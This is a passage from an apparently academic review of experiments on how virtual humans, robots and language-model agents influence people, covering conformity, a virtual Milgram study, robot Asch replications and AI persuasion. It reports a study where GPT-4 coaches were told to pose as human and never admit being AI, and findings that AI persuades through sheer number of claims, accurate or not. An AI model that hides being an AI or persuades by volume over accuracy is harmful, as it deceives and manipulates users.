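However, the threshold model fits these results less well than it first appears. Under the model, characters presented as people should have had nearly as much influence as people in the room, however crudely they behaved. Instead, they had about as much influence as characters presented as AI. Participants may not have believed the story about other students in headsets, but in that case the study did not test the effect of belief. The two studies also took place in different countries, and only the real people gave their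 answers aloud. Bocian and colleagues urge caution about the comparison.

The researchers suspect that the conformity was informational, partly because they chose behaviour that was only moderately wrong, which left people unsure how to judge it. They also doubt that anyone would want an AI's approval. If they are right, people may accept a program's judgement of someone's character for much the same reason they accept its judgement of a line.

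### A virtual victim

In all these experiments, people could conform without hurting anyone. Stanley Milgram called this signal conformity and distinguished it from action conformity, in which people do what the group wants, with consequences for someone else. *An Embodied Perspective as a Victim of Sexual Harassment in Virtual Reality* describes one of his experiments on action conformity, in which two people working for him pressed participants to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks. Participants appeared to do so, but without this pressure they tended to choose the weakest shocks.

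In Milgram's best-known experiments, an authority figure, the experimenter, told participants to shock a "learner" in another room after each mistake in a memory test. The shocks were fake, but participants did not know this. In one version, 65% of the 40 participants continued to the maximum of 450 volts despite the learner's screams.

Researchers could not ethically repeat this deception today. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) used a virtual learner instead, and all 34 participants knew that neither she nor the shocks were real. The participants sat beside a real experimenter in a small room with projection screens for walls. They read out word tests, and after each wrong answer they turned up a dial and pressed a button to deliver the shock.

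Twenty-three participants saw the learner as a life-sized woman behind a window. She showed increasing discomfort, protested that she had never agreed to this and asked to stop. At the second-to-last shock, her head slumped forward and she stopped responding. The other 11 saw and heard her only during a brief introduction. After that, her answers appeared as text and she never protested.

| | Saw and heard the learner (23 people) | Text only (11 people) |
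|---|---|---|
| Stopped before the last shock | 6 | 0 |
| Wanted to stop, or did | 12 | 1 |
| Heart rate before the test (beats per minute) | 70.2 | 77.7 |
| Heart rate at the start of the test | 74.4 | 82.0 |
| Heart rate at the end of the test | 78.0 | 78.7 |

Both groups' heart rates rose when the test began, but only the heart rates of those who could see and hear the learner rose again by the end. Their skin conductance around each shock was also higher than the other group's, and the difference emerged in the later shocks, when the learner was more distressed. Some participants spoke to her without being asked to, and two admitted stressing the correct word to help her.

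The evidence that people refused is weaker. Six people stopped in one group and none in the other, but with groups this small the difference could be chance (p = 0.15 on an exact test). Three of the six gave 19 of the 20 shocks, so they stopped only after the learner had slumped forward. The groups differed significantly in how many people wanted to stop, although 5 of the 12 who wanted to stop knew Milgram's study well and may have guessed what a decent person was supposed to do. Knowing the study was not significantly related to wanting to stop, but the sample was too small to rule out a relationship.

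The authority in this study was the experimenter, a real person, and the virtual human's influence pushed participants towards stopping, so the study did not test obedience to a virtual human. The 17 people who saw her and still gave every shock may have been obeying the experimenter, or they may have seen no reason to stop because she was not real.

The comparison also does not isolate realism, because the learner in the text condition never objected. A learner who typed "please stop" might also have caused stress and led some participants to withdraw. Slater and colleagues reasonably attribute the difference in heart rate to the learner's protests, but the conditions differed in what she said as well as in how realistically she was presented. A better comparison would give both groups the same protests, one as text and the other through her voice, face and movements.

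The reactions were strong enough to raise ethical questions. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a 2025 review, quotes a critic who thought the experience could traumatise participants even though it was virtual.

### Do considered decisions need more realism?

The threshold model predicts that a program needs more realism to change a considered decision than to produce an automatic reaction. In the virtual Milgram study, half of those who saw the learner wanted to stop but only a quarter did. This gap seems consistent with the model, but it is not a sign that the learner lacked realism, because people under authority also obeyed despite distress when the victim seemed real. Almost all of Milgram's participants showed distress, and in one version 65% still went on to the end.

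The harder line task, the blackjack game and the moral judgements suggest that even crude agents can affect considered decisions. If every such change counts as social influence, the model's prediction looks wrong. But defenders of the model can fairly exclude informational conformity, because the model is about when people respond to a character as they would to a person, and people in Midden's experiment followed plain computers just as readily.

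Normative conformity is a better test of the model, and the easy line task was the clearest attempt to produce it in virtual reality. Participants almost never gave in, as the model would predict if the agents were not realistic enough. But the model also predicts that people will give in when they think other people control the characters, however the characters behave. The 12 participants under pressure who were told that people controlled the characters gave only six wrong answers out of 96. They may not have believed it, since they reported no more social presence than the others, or they may not have cared what strangers in another lab thought of them.

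These experiments therefore leave the prediction largely untested. In the one that came closest to testing it, eye contact lowered people's confidence but did not detectably change their answers, which could mean that it was realistic enough to affect a feeling but not a decision. However, eye contact did not significantly change how quickly people answered, which is probably the more automatic response.

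A fairer test would use a task of medium difficulty, on which a group of real people reliably changes some of the participants' answers but not most. Researchers could then have a virtual group give the same answers as the real group and vary how realistically it behaves. They would record participants' stress and answers, then ask for the answers again in private. If the model is right, more realistic behaviour should increase the number of answers that participants later take back by more than it increases their stress.

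## Physical robots

In several experiments with virtual groups, participants may not have believed what the researchers told them about who was in control. This is less of a problem with a physical robot because participants can see that it is a machine, although they may still suspect that someone is operating it from another room. Researchers can also change a robot's behaviour while keeping its plastic body the same, so they can test whether behaviour has influence without a human appearance.

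Many experiments in this area use Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall with a head, arms, legs and lights for eyes. Its body limits how realistic its behaviour can be. It can't move its eyes, so it has to turn its whole head to look at someone, and its joints can't reproduce every human gesture. A robot shares the room with people, which might give it influence that a character on a screen lacks.

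### Gaze and gestures

Robots can change people's decisions by how they move. In *Designing persuasive robots* (Chidambaram, Chiang and Mutlu, 2012), a robot made suggestions while people ranked items by their usefulness for survival. People complied more when the robot used nonverbal cues. Gestures were only one of these cues, so the study did not isolate their effect.

DeSteno (2012) used a robot because it allows more precise control than an actor, who may change expression or tone unintentionally. A study of human pairs had identified a set of nonverbal cues that predicted how people behaved in an economic exchange. Varying those cues in a robot changed how trustworthy people thought it was and how they then dealt with it.

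Ratings and influence do not always change together. In *Combining Robotic Persuasive Strategies* (Ham, Cuijpers and Cabibihan, 2015), a Nao robot told the fable of the boy who cried wolf to 64 people, who listened in pairs. The researchers had filmed a professional actor telling the story and programmed the robot to copy him, using 21 gestures and 8 ways of directing its gaze. For some pairs the robot looked at each listener equally, and for others it stared at a point between them. It gestured for half the pairs in each group.

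Listeners then rated the lying boy on nine scales from −3 to 3, such as "bad" to "good". Ham and colleagues took a lower rating as a sign that the story had persuaded listeners that lying is wrong. The averages below exclude 16 people who misjudged whether the robot had looked at them, but the pattern was the same when they were included.

| Average rating of the boy | No gestures | Gestures |
|---|---|---|
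| Robot stared between the listeners | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Robot looked at the listeners | 0.45 | 0.07 |

When the robot stared between the listeners, gestures made it significantly less persuasive. When it looked at them, gestures seemed to help, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.10).

Ham and colleagues conclude that gaze makes a robot more persuasive, since people it looked at rated the boy lower on average (0.26 against 0.61). But in the table, this advantage comes entirely from the robot that gestured. Without gestures, people rated the boy slightly higher when the robot looked at them. The robot that did both was also not clearly more persuasive than the robot that did neither. The difference was 0.20 points, with a 95% confidence interval of nearly ±0.4 points because each group had only about 12 people. The experiment is therefore better evidence that mismatched behaviour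 can make a robot less persuasive than that realistic behaviour makes it more so.

Ham and colleagues suggest that the gestures backfired because each listener thought the robot was trying to persuade the other one. This is plausible, but the robot looked at the empty space between the listeners, and vigorous gestures aimed at nobody may simply have seemed odd. Repeating the experiment with one listener could separate these explanations, because that listener could not think the robot was addressing someone else.

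Testing listeners in pairs also makes the results less certain than they look. Ham and colleagues analysed the listeners as separate individuals, but two people at the same performance may affect each other's reactions. If so, the 48 listeners provide less information than 48 people tested alone would.

Neither gaze nor gestures significantly changed what people thought of the robot itself, including how humanlike, likeable and intelligent it seemed.

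Under revised ethopoeia, each additional social cue should strengthen the response, so the finding that gestures without gaze made a robot less persuasive is a problem for the theory. An earlier experiment by Vossen, Ham and Midden, which Ham and colleagues describe, also found that the effects of cues do not simply add up. An agent gave people feedback by voice or by changing a light, and through a robot or an ordinary computer case. A voice and a robot body each made the agent more persuasive, but having both was no better than having one. Plain ethopoeia can explain this result, since one cue may be enough to trigger the whole response, but it has more trouble explaining why adding gestures would make a robot less persuasive.

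### Adults under pressure from robots

A robot that can influence someone's opinion of a character in a fable may still be unable to make them give an answer they know is wrong. Several teams have tested this by replacing the actors in Asch's experiment with robots.

In *Participants conform to humans but not to humanoid robots*, Beckner, Racz and colleagues (2016) seated New Zealand students with either four actors or four Nao robots. Each robot wore a different outfit and spoke with recordings of one of the actors. The groups judged lines and gave the past tenses of English verbs. The actors and robots always chose the regular "-ed" form, even when this produced a word like "runned". Other students did the tasks alone.

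| Share of regular past tenses | Alone | With robots | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs with one accepted form, such as "run" | 6% | 11% | 27% |
| Verbs with two accepted forms, such as "dive" | 39% | 43% | 59% |

Students conformed to people but not significantly to robots. Hearing "-ed" repeatedly might make anyone more likely to use it, but that can't explain why people had so much more effect, because both groups heard the same voices use the same pattern. The actors were human and also behaved more naturally than the robots, so the comparison doesn't show which difference gave them more influence.

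The robots may still have had a small effect. For verbs with two accepted forms, human company multiplied the odds of a regular answer (the chance of giving one divided by the chance of not giving one) by about 3.9. Robots multiplied them by about 1.2, but that group had only 19 students, so the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval about 0.5 to 3.1).

The line task has a different weakness. The researchers first tested 107 sets of lines on students working alone, chose the 15 sets that caused the most mistakes as the ambiguous ones, and then used the same students' mistakes as the baseline. Some of those sets will have caused so many mistakes partly by chance, so a new group working alone would tend to make fewer. This bias could have hidden a modest amount of conformity to the robots.

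*A peer pressure experiment* (Brandstetter et al., 2014) had already reported that people conformed to human peers but not to robots in a visual and a verbal task. The two papers share most of their authors and appear to describe the same experiment, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

People sometimes adopt a machine's way of speaking, but Beckner and colleagues point out that this need not be a social response. Someone talking to a computer may copy its words because they doubt it will understand any others. The verb task avoided this problem because the students were not trying to communicate with the robots.

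Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) copied Asch's experiment more closely in *Children conform, adults resist*, using his line lengths on a television screen. They assigned 60 adults to do the task alone, with three other people or with three Nao robots. The accompanying people or robots gave a wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds.

The researchers tried to make the robots seem like individuals. Each had its own voice and eye colour, blinked at random and made small head and hand movements. After answering, a robot sometimes looked at the participant for a second and a half, which was meant to add social pressure. The experimenter also made eye contact with the robots while explaining the task. But the robots followed a script throughout and did not react to anything the participant did, including entering the room.

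When the group was wrong, being with other people cut the odds of a correct answer by about 80%. Adults with robots did no worse than adults working alone, and were estimated to do slightly better. The results don't rule out a small negative effect of robots, since the 95% confidence interval includes a cut in the odds of more than a third, but that would still be much smaller than the effect of people.

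As Vollmer and colleagues argue, this is evidence against plain ethopoeia, because adults did not automatically treat the robots as they treated people. The result is also more informative than the earlier failures to produce conformity with virtual humans on an easy line task. Those experiments had no comparison group of real people, so the task might not have produced conformity in anyone. Here, adults did conform when people gave wrong answers about the same lines.

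The threshold model can explain the result, since a robot is obviously not a person and these robots did not behave much like people. But the experiment does not test the model's prediction that more humanlike behaviour would make up for not being human. To test this, the researchers would have had to compare these robots with identical ones that, for instance, greeted the participant, turned to whoever was speaking and looked surprised when someone disagreed.

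Most people are also unlikely to be the only human in a group of robots. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Adults still can't resist*, therefore used Asch's method to study groups in which robots were the minority. They concluded that a social robot can induce normative conformity in adults. The people in a mixed group also create pressure, so the robot's own contribution is the difference in conformity between that group and the same group without the robot.

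### Children

Vollmer and colleagues also tested 43 children aged seven to nine at a primary school, 21 of them alone and 22 with the robots. Children with the robots gave significantly fewer correct answers when the robots were wrong (p = 0.002), and 74% of their mistakes matched the robots' answer.

The researchers reject the possibility that the robots merely distracted the children, because the children did no worse on the rounds when the robots were right. But if distracted children also followed the robots, the robots' correct answers would have helped them on those rounds and could have hidden the distraction. The matching mistakes are better evidence that the children followed the robots, because each round had two wrong answers, and children who were only guessing would have had no reason to prefer the one the robots gave.

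It is less certain that the children conformed to fit in. They may have found the lines harder to judge than adults did and taken the robots' answers as information. They may also have been obeying the adult who had brought the robots. Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that it would still be indirect peer pressure, since robots usually belong to a person or organisation. The reason the children conformed makes little difference to a parent worried about what a robot might tell a child to buy. It matters more for theory, because a child who obeys the experimenter through a robot is not responding to the robot as a companion.

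The title's contrast between children and adults also goes further than the evidence. The two experiments took place in different settings, and the researchers told adults that the study was about visual discrimination in humans and robots but told children that they were taking an eye test. They report a significant effect in one age group but not in the other, and did not test whether the two effects differed. No children did the task with other children who gave wrong answers, so it is also unclear whether robots influenced them as much as their classmates would have.

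### When the answer is uncertain

Adults may resist robots on easy questions because they can see that the robots are wrong. Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018) suspected this, so they chose a task without an obvious answer for *Humans Conform to Robots*.

Thirty participants played a version of Dixit, a card game with whimsical pictures, with three robots. The robots were modified Keepon toys, snowman-shaped foam figures 15 centimetres tall. In each of 20 rounds, the players heard a word, such as "irony", and privately chose which of six pictures suited it best. They could then change their choice before hearing the correct answer. Half the participants saw how many players had chosen each picture before deciding whether to change.

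In six rounds, the robots all chose a reasonable picture that the participant had not chosen. Participants who could see the choices switched 29% of the time (about 26 of 90 opportunities), compared with 6% (about 5 of 90) for those who could not.

Salomons and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier experiments to how much people trusted themselves and the group. In Asch's experiment, people were sure of their own answer but had good reason to trust the others' eyesight. In versions with robots, people were just as sure of their answer but had less reason to trust the group, so they ignored it. In the card game, people were unsure of their own answer, so the robots' choices were worth considering even if people did not know how competent the robots were.

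Other details of the experiment fit this explanation. In one round, every participant chose a picture of a hand holding a tornado for the word "control", and none of those who then saw the robots disagree changed their mind. When Salomons and colleagues asked participants whether the robots had made them change an answer, 69% of those who saw the choices said that the robots, or the group as a whole, might know better. Nobody mentioned peer pressure, although those who reported feeling more pressure on a rating scale switched more often.

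But uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, because Beckner and colleagues included ambiguous lines and verbs and still found no significant conformity to robots. Their flawed baseline could explain the result for the lines but not for the verbs. Perhaps the students saw no reason to take advice about English, their native language, from a robot. The card game had a hidden correct answer that robots might be good at finding. It may also have been a more sensitive test, because it recorded whether each person changed their own first answer, whereas Beckner and colleagues compared different groups of students.

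If trust in the robots' competence matters, people should follow them less after seeing them make a mistake. Salomons and colleagues looked at what participants did in the next round in which the robots disagreed with them:

| What the participant did last time | Followed the robots next time |
|---|---|
| Switched, and was right | 55% |
| Switched, and was wrong | 29% |
| Kept their own answer, and was right | 25% |
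| Kept their own answer, and was wrong | 26% |

The researchers conclude that participants stopped conforming once they had switched to the robots' answer and been wrong. The first two rows suggest this, but they are based on at most 26 switches. Participants who had switched and been wrong also followed the robots about as often as those who had kept their own answer last time, so being wrong did not make them unusually resistant.

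The last two rows are harder to explain by trust. In these rounds, either the participant's first answer or the robots' answer was correct, so people who kept their own answer and were wrong usually saw that the robots had been right. Yet they were no more likely to follow the robots next time than people who had just seen the robots fail. Participants may have paid attention to the robots' record only when they had relied on the robots.

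A better experiment would assign some people to robots that are usually right and others to robots that are usually wrong, and give both groups some questions with clear answers and some without. If Salomons and colleagues' proposed account is correct, a robot's record of being right should matter most when the answer is unclear.

Their experiment provides little evidence about whether the robots' behaviour gave them influence. The robots were silent in the six test rounds, and their choices appeared on a screen as anonymous red crosses. Crosses from three unseen computers might have had the same effect. The information on the screen seems to have changed people's answers, but participants who saw the choices did not rate the robots as significantly more lifelike, likeable or intelligent than the other participants did.

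Shiomi and Hagita varied the behaviour of a group of robots in a version of the line task that Salomons and colleagues describe. In one condition, the robots coordinated their movements, each looking at the previous and next robots before answering. In the other, they did not. People did not conform significantly in either condition. But the task had a clear right answer, so coordinated movement might still increase robots' influence when people are unsure.

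### Sharing the room

Researchers often show people pictures, videos or simulations of robots because real ones are expensive and break down. If being in the same room gives a robot more influence, these studies will underestimate the influence of physical robots.

*Virtually the Same or Realistically Different* (Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies that compared a robot in the room with a version of the same kind of robot on a screen or in virtual reality. It calculated the average correlation between whether the robot was physical or virtual and each of three outcomes. A correlation of zero means that the robot's physical presence made no difference.

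| Outcome | Studies | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| How humanlike the robot seemed | 11 | −0.01 | −0.18 to 0.15 |
| Social presence | 9 | −0.12 | −0.41 to 0.16 |
| Engagement | 9 | −0.19 | −0.41 to 0.04 |

None of the differences was significant, and Esterwood and colleagues conclude that virtual robots are a viable alternative for research. The evidence supports this conclusion reasonably well for how humanlike a robot seems, but not for social presence and engagement. A correlation of 0.41 is equivalent to a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations between two groups of equal size, so the true average differences could be large.

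Differences between the studies, rather than chance, accounted for between 64% and 79% of the variation in their results, so physical presence probably matters in some situations and not in others. The researchers also checked whether it mattered if the virtual robot appeared on a screen or in a headset. For social presence, the average correlation was −0.25 for screens and almost exactly zero for headsets. A headset may make the robot seem to share the room, which would explain the difference, but with seven studies of screens and four of headsets, both estimates are too imprecise to tell.

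Esterwood and colleagues also argue that their results support prioritising a robot's behaviour over its physical presence. But they did not compare robots that behaved differently, so their finding that physical presence makes little difference does not show that behaviour has a large effect.

More importantly, Esterwood and colleagues did not examine persuasion or compliance. They describe an earlier meta-analysis by Roesler and colleagues, which found that physical robots did better on objective measures but not on subjective ones. Esterwood and colleagues say their own results contradict this, because they found no significant difference in objective measures of engagement, such as how long people looked at the robot or interacted with it. But their estimate came from only five studies, and its confidence interval, which runs from −0.61 to 0.26, is compatible with a large advantage for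 physical robots, a moderate disadvantage or no difference.

Even a clear advantage for physical robots could have several causes. A robot in the room is usually larger than one on a screen, appears in three dimensions, and could in principle touch someone or knock something over. Researchers could narrow these down by having the same robot give the same advice in person, over a life-sized live video link and as a life-sized figure in virtual reality. If people followed the physical robot's advice more than that of the other two, sharing the room would matter in itself. If the virtual reality version was as persuasive as the physical robot, appearing to share the room would be enough.

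## Agents that converse through language models

Few of the robots and virtual humans in these experiments could hold a conversation. When Blascovich and colleagues proposed the threshold model in 2002, they thought artificial intelligence was too weak to make a virtual human fully responsive, so experimenters used scripts, recordings and hidden operators. The Rapport Agent nodded but could not understand speech, and the virtual counsellor could answer only the lines that people picked from a menu.

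Large language models have removed much of this limitation. A language model is software that learns from large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, including a conversation. A character that uses one can respond to what a person means, for example by answering a question nobody anticipated, returning to something the person mentioned five minutes earlier or addressing an objection.

Agents that converse through language models are more responsive than scripted ones but harder to study. In a scripted experiment, everyone hears the same words, so a difference between groups can't be due to the words. With a language model, each person hears something different, and changing the agent's body or voice may also change what people say to it and what it replies.

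### How a conversing agent works

Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, describe a typical system. A person wearing a headset talks to a character, and the software produces each reply in five steps:

1. The person presses a button on a hand controller to show that they have finished speaking.
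2. Speech recognition software transcribes what they said.
3. A language model receives the transcript, along with the conversation so far and instructions about the character's role, and writes a reply.
4. Speech synthesis software turns the reply into a recording.
5. A game engine plays the recording and moves the character's lips to match.

Simple rules control the rest of the body. For example, the characters turn their heads towards a person who is speaking to them.

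The transcript keeps the words but not the tone of voice, so a sincere "great" and a sarcastic one reach the model as the same text. The steps also take time, and replies began after about 1.5 seconds on average. People in conversation typically leave a gap of around 0.2 seconds and sometimes start before the other person has finished. They can do this because they predict how a sentence will end, but software that waits for the whole transcript can't start its reply until the speaker stops.

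Without the button, the software would have to infer whether a silence means that the person has finished or is still thinking. If it responds too early, the character interrupts, and if it waits longer to avoid this, the delay grows. People signal that they are finishing by looking up or lowering their pitch, but a system that works only from a transcript can't detect those signals.

### Delays

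Maslych and colleagues tested how much the delay before a character's reply matters. Fifty-four people ran errands in virtual reality, such as returning a shirt to a shop, and talked to nine characters. The characters waited 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds before replying. While waiting, some did nothing, some had a rotating icon above their heads, and some touched their chin or the back of their head and said something like "Hmm, let's see".

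At the end, participants chose the characters they had liked most and least:

| | 1.5 seconds | 4 seconds | 6.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked most | 31 | 12 | 11 |
| Liked least | 9 | 12 | 33 |

When characters did nothing during the wait, those that took 6.5 seconds to reply were rated worse than those that took 1.5 seconds on all six measures, including competence and discomfort. A 4-second wait made them seem slower but did not significantly worsen the other ratings. The thinking gestures made characters seem quicker after the two longer waits but did not significantly improve the other ratings at any particular delay. The icon had no significant benefit.

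*Behavioral and Symbolic Fillers as Delay Mitigation for Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) found wider benefits in a smaller experiment. Its 24 participants found agents more humanlike and felt more presence when the agents filled delays with speech and gestures. The only effect of progress bars was that people looked away from the agent's face more often. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because Maslych and colleagues corrected for 36 comparisons, which makes modest effects hard to detect.

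Hiding the delay may reduce trust. *Wait for It* (2026) compared spoken fillers, gestures and a visible status display in an experiment with 18 people. It concludes that designers face a trade-off, because showing what the system is doing helps trust while staying in character helps presence. Because the sample was so small, this conclusion is better treated as a hypothesis.

These experiments mostly measured impressions, so they leave open whether a slow agent is less persuasive. It could be, because Maslych and colleagues cite evidence that people can take a wait of 4.5 to 5 seconds as a negative response. If someone asks a virtual doctor whether a treatment is safe, a five-second delay might sound like doubt. In text chat, however, people tend to prefer a short delay to an instant reply because it seems more realistic, so the most realistic delay depends on the medium.

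### Gestures that fit the words

According to *Can LLMs Generate Behaviors for Embodied Virtual Agents Based on Personality Traits?* (2025), many systems generate speech and body movement separately, which may make them less able to adapt to a conversation. A character might smile while giving bad news because the software that controls its face has no information about the news. *Large Language Models for Virtual Human Gesture Selection* (2025) explores one possible remedy, which is to have a language model choose the gestures as well.

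However, a mismatch between words and body can be realistic. People shrug to soften a claim, or look irritated while saying that everything is fine. *When Words and Bodies Disagree* (2026) used a language model to select nonverbal behaviour that either matched a virtual human's words or contradicted them. The study used videos of the results to test whether viewers noticed a difference in the character's attitude and emotions. It also tested whether the behaviour could strengthen a statement, soften it or reveal a feeling that the words concealed. A realistic agent would need to produce such contradictions when they mean something and avoid them otherwise.

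It is also unclear how to measure whether such details matter without questionnaires. *Enhancing Perceived Social Presence of Embodied Conversational Agents*, Ehret's 2025 dissertation from RWTH Aachen University, examines voice, gestures, turn-taking signals and listening signals in virtual reality. Ehret deliberately made agents perform worse to test whether people's memory for what they heard could serve as an objective measure of social presence and mental effort. The idea is sensible, because people who have to work harder to follow a speaker may remember less. But distracting lip movements could also impair recall without changing the sense that someone was there. Recall may be more useful as a measure in its own right, since people can hardly act on advice they didn't take in.

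### Health coaches in virtual reality

Lim, Schmälzle and Bente (2024), in *Artificial social influence via human-embodied AI agent interaction in immersive virtual reality*, ran an early experiment that gave a language model a virtual body and measured a real choice. They connected GPT-4 to virtual health coaches who sat in a living room. The coaches' eyes followed the participant and their lips moved roughly in time with their speech, but they gave few other nonverbal signals. The researchers instructed them to build rapport, tell stories about themselves as if they were human and never admit to being an AI.

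Sixty people each spent about five minutes getting acquainted with a coach and another five discussing health with it. Nineteen had a virtual coach of their own gender, 21 had one of another gender, and 20 typed to a text-only coach with the same instructions. Afterwards, the researchers offered them snacks, supposedly as a thank-you, and noted whether they took a healthy one (nuts or fruit snacks) or an unhealthy one (cookies or sugary crackers).

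People who met a virtual coach reported more social presence than those who typed, by about half a standard deviation, and a much stronger sense of being in the same place as the coach. The people who met the coach wore headsets and spoke aloud, so these differences can't be attributed to the coach's behaviour alone.

The researchers expected people to like a coach of their own gender more and to be more influenced by it. Matching gender did not significantly affect how much people liked the coach, though women liked the coaches more than men did. *Artificial Social Influence*, a paper on very similar coaches, reports that participants rated some aspects of the interaction more favourably when the coach's gender differed from their own.

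Gaze and snack choice followed a similar pattern. The statistics that Lim and colleagues report imply these figures:

| Participant and coach | Share of conversation spent looking at coach | Chose a healthy snack |
|---|---|---|
| Man, male coach | 49% | 4 of 9 |
| Man, female coach | 72% | 5 of 6 |
| Woman, male coach | 73% | 9 of 12 |
| Woman, female coach | 63% | 5 of 10 |

Men looked at female coaches significantly longer than at male ones. People also chose healthy snacks somewhat more often after talking to a coach of the other gender, but Lim and colleagues treat this difference as not significant. The groups were so small that most of the difference would have disappeared if two or three people had chosen differently.

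The null result is about gender and provides little evidence about realism. Lim and colleagues conclude that embodiment is crucial to AI's influence on behaviour, but they analysed snack choice only among people who had met a virtual coach, not among those who had typed. The experiment shows that a virtual body can increase presence, but not that it makes advice more effective.

### Speaking characters against text

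In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared speaking with a visible character about sustainability to typing to a chatbot, in a study of 576 people. The character was a beluga whale, a likeness of the activist Greta Thunberg, a likeness of the actor Emma Watson or an unnamed woman. A control group had no conversation. All the agents had the same facts about packaging and recycling.

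Before and after, participants chose one product from each of four pairs. The products in each pair had the same price but different amounts of packaging, and nobody bought anything. The researchers also asked about environmental attitudes and willingness to donate.

The unnamed woman is the fairest comparison with the chatbot, because neither had a special identity. After adjustment for people's earlier choices and characteristics, those who talked to her picked about 0.4 more low-packaging products out of four than those who used the chatbot (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.67). Those who used the chatbot picked no more than those who had no conversation. Unusually, the speaking character had more influence without making a better impression. People rated the woman and the chatbot as equally credible, with an average of 4.69 out of 7 for each.

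However, the woman did not significantly outperform the chatbot on general environmental attitudes, and none of the agents changed willingness to donate or share information about climate change. About two months later, people who had talked to the woman no longer chose significantly more low-packaging products than the control group; only those who had talked to the whale did. Half the original participants did not return for this follow-up.

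Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn acknowledge that they changed the picture and the voice and switched from typing to speaking all at once. Any of these changes could have produced the effect. The wording also differed. By an automated count, 84% of the chatbot's passages encouraged reflection, compared with 72% of the woman's. The instructions also limited all the agents to introducing one packaging comparison unless someone asked for figures, which may have kept the chatbot from using the main advantage of text.

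*Future You* (2025) also compared media. It divided 92 people into four groups of 23. Three groups talked to simulations of themselves thirty years older, one through text, one through a clone of their own voice and one through an animated portrait. The control group talked to a neutral voice. Compared with the control, all three versions improved hope, motivation and people's sense of connection to their future selves, and the animated portrait made the future self most vivid. But with groups this small, two versions would have to differ by about 0.6 standard deviations to reach significance, so the study could easily have missed moderate differences between them.

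People who typed also talked mostly about careers and business, while those who saw the portrait talked more about the meaning of life. Jain and Wang (2026), in *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*, similarly found that in 957 debates between university students and an AI, the spoken debates were wordier and more repetitive than the typed ones but covered a wider range of ideas. When a study compares a speaking character with a chatbot, the content of the conversations therefore usually differs too.

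Experiments that change only the voice are easier to interpret. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, 4,300 people talked by phone with AI agents that tried to change their minds on a political topic. The agents had the same instructions but either a male-sounding or a female-sounding voice. The voices were equally persuasive overall, but agents with female-sounding voices did worse when they argued for positions that clashed with gender stereotypes. Jia's *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* reports a field experiment with a voice chatbot for customers, in which gentle and stern tones worked better than a flirtatious one, but no voice was best in every situation. A voice, like a face, can evidently affect persuasion by suggesting who is speaking and with what attitude. Neither experiment tested whether a more realistic voice is more persuasive.

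### Persuasion without a face or a voice

The largest effects of conversational AI on opinion come from systems with no face, body or voice. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 typed conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human without being told which, and rated it again. The human persuaders included debaters who had competed at world championship level, and bonuses of £1,000 were on offer.

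The AI moved people about 14 points further towards its position than a non-political conversation did, and 6 points further than the debaters did. The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, and created a version of the AI that wrote about as briefly and slowly as a human debater.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Persuasion compared with unconstrained AI |
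|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 points |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 | −4.2 points |

People rated the AI constrained to write at a human pace and length as more humanlike than the unconstrained one, by 7.5 points out of 100, but it was less persuasive.

The constrained AI was probably less persuasive because it conveyed much less information, not because it was more humanlike. It made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, while the unconstrained AI made about 37. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, they found no significant difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI. Accuracy seemed to matter less, since the number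 of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number.

The conversations changed people's actions as well as their opinions. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on another subject, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

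Other studies show that text alone can persuade. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, though some were more persuasive than others. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) summarises earlier research with nearly 77,000 people, which found that small models could be trained to be as persuasive as very large ones. None of the models had a body, so these differences in persuasiveness came from what they wrote.

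There is less evidence on persuasion by voice. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), an AI changed people's opinions more than a control conversation did in both text and audio. But only 24 people used audio, and they could also read a transcript, so the study can't show which medium works better.

### Information or conversation?

One explanation for these results is that the information alone persuades people. They may accept a chatbot's claims as they would figures from a reference book, which would be informational conformity. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research consistent with this, in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. If this explanation is right, the results, like other cases of informational conformity, have little bearing on the threshold model.

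Alternatively, the conversation itself may be a form of behavioural realism. Answering someone's objection is at least as human a response as nodding while they make it. If so, a chatbot with no face may be more realistic, in the way that matters for changing minds, than a virtual human with lifelike skin and a fixed script. It would still be unrealistic in other ways, such as producing nearly 300 words in under a second.

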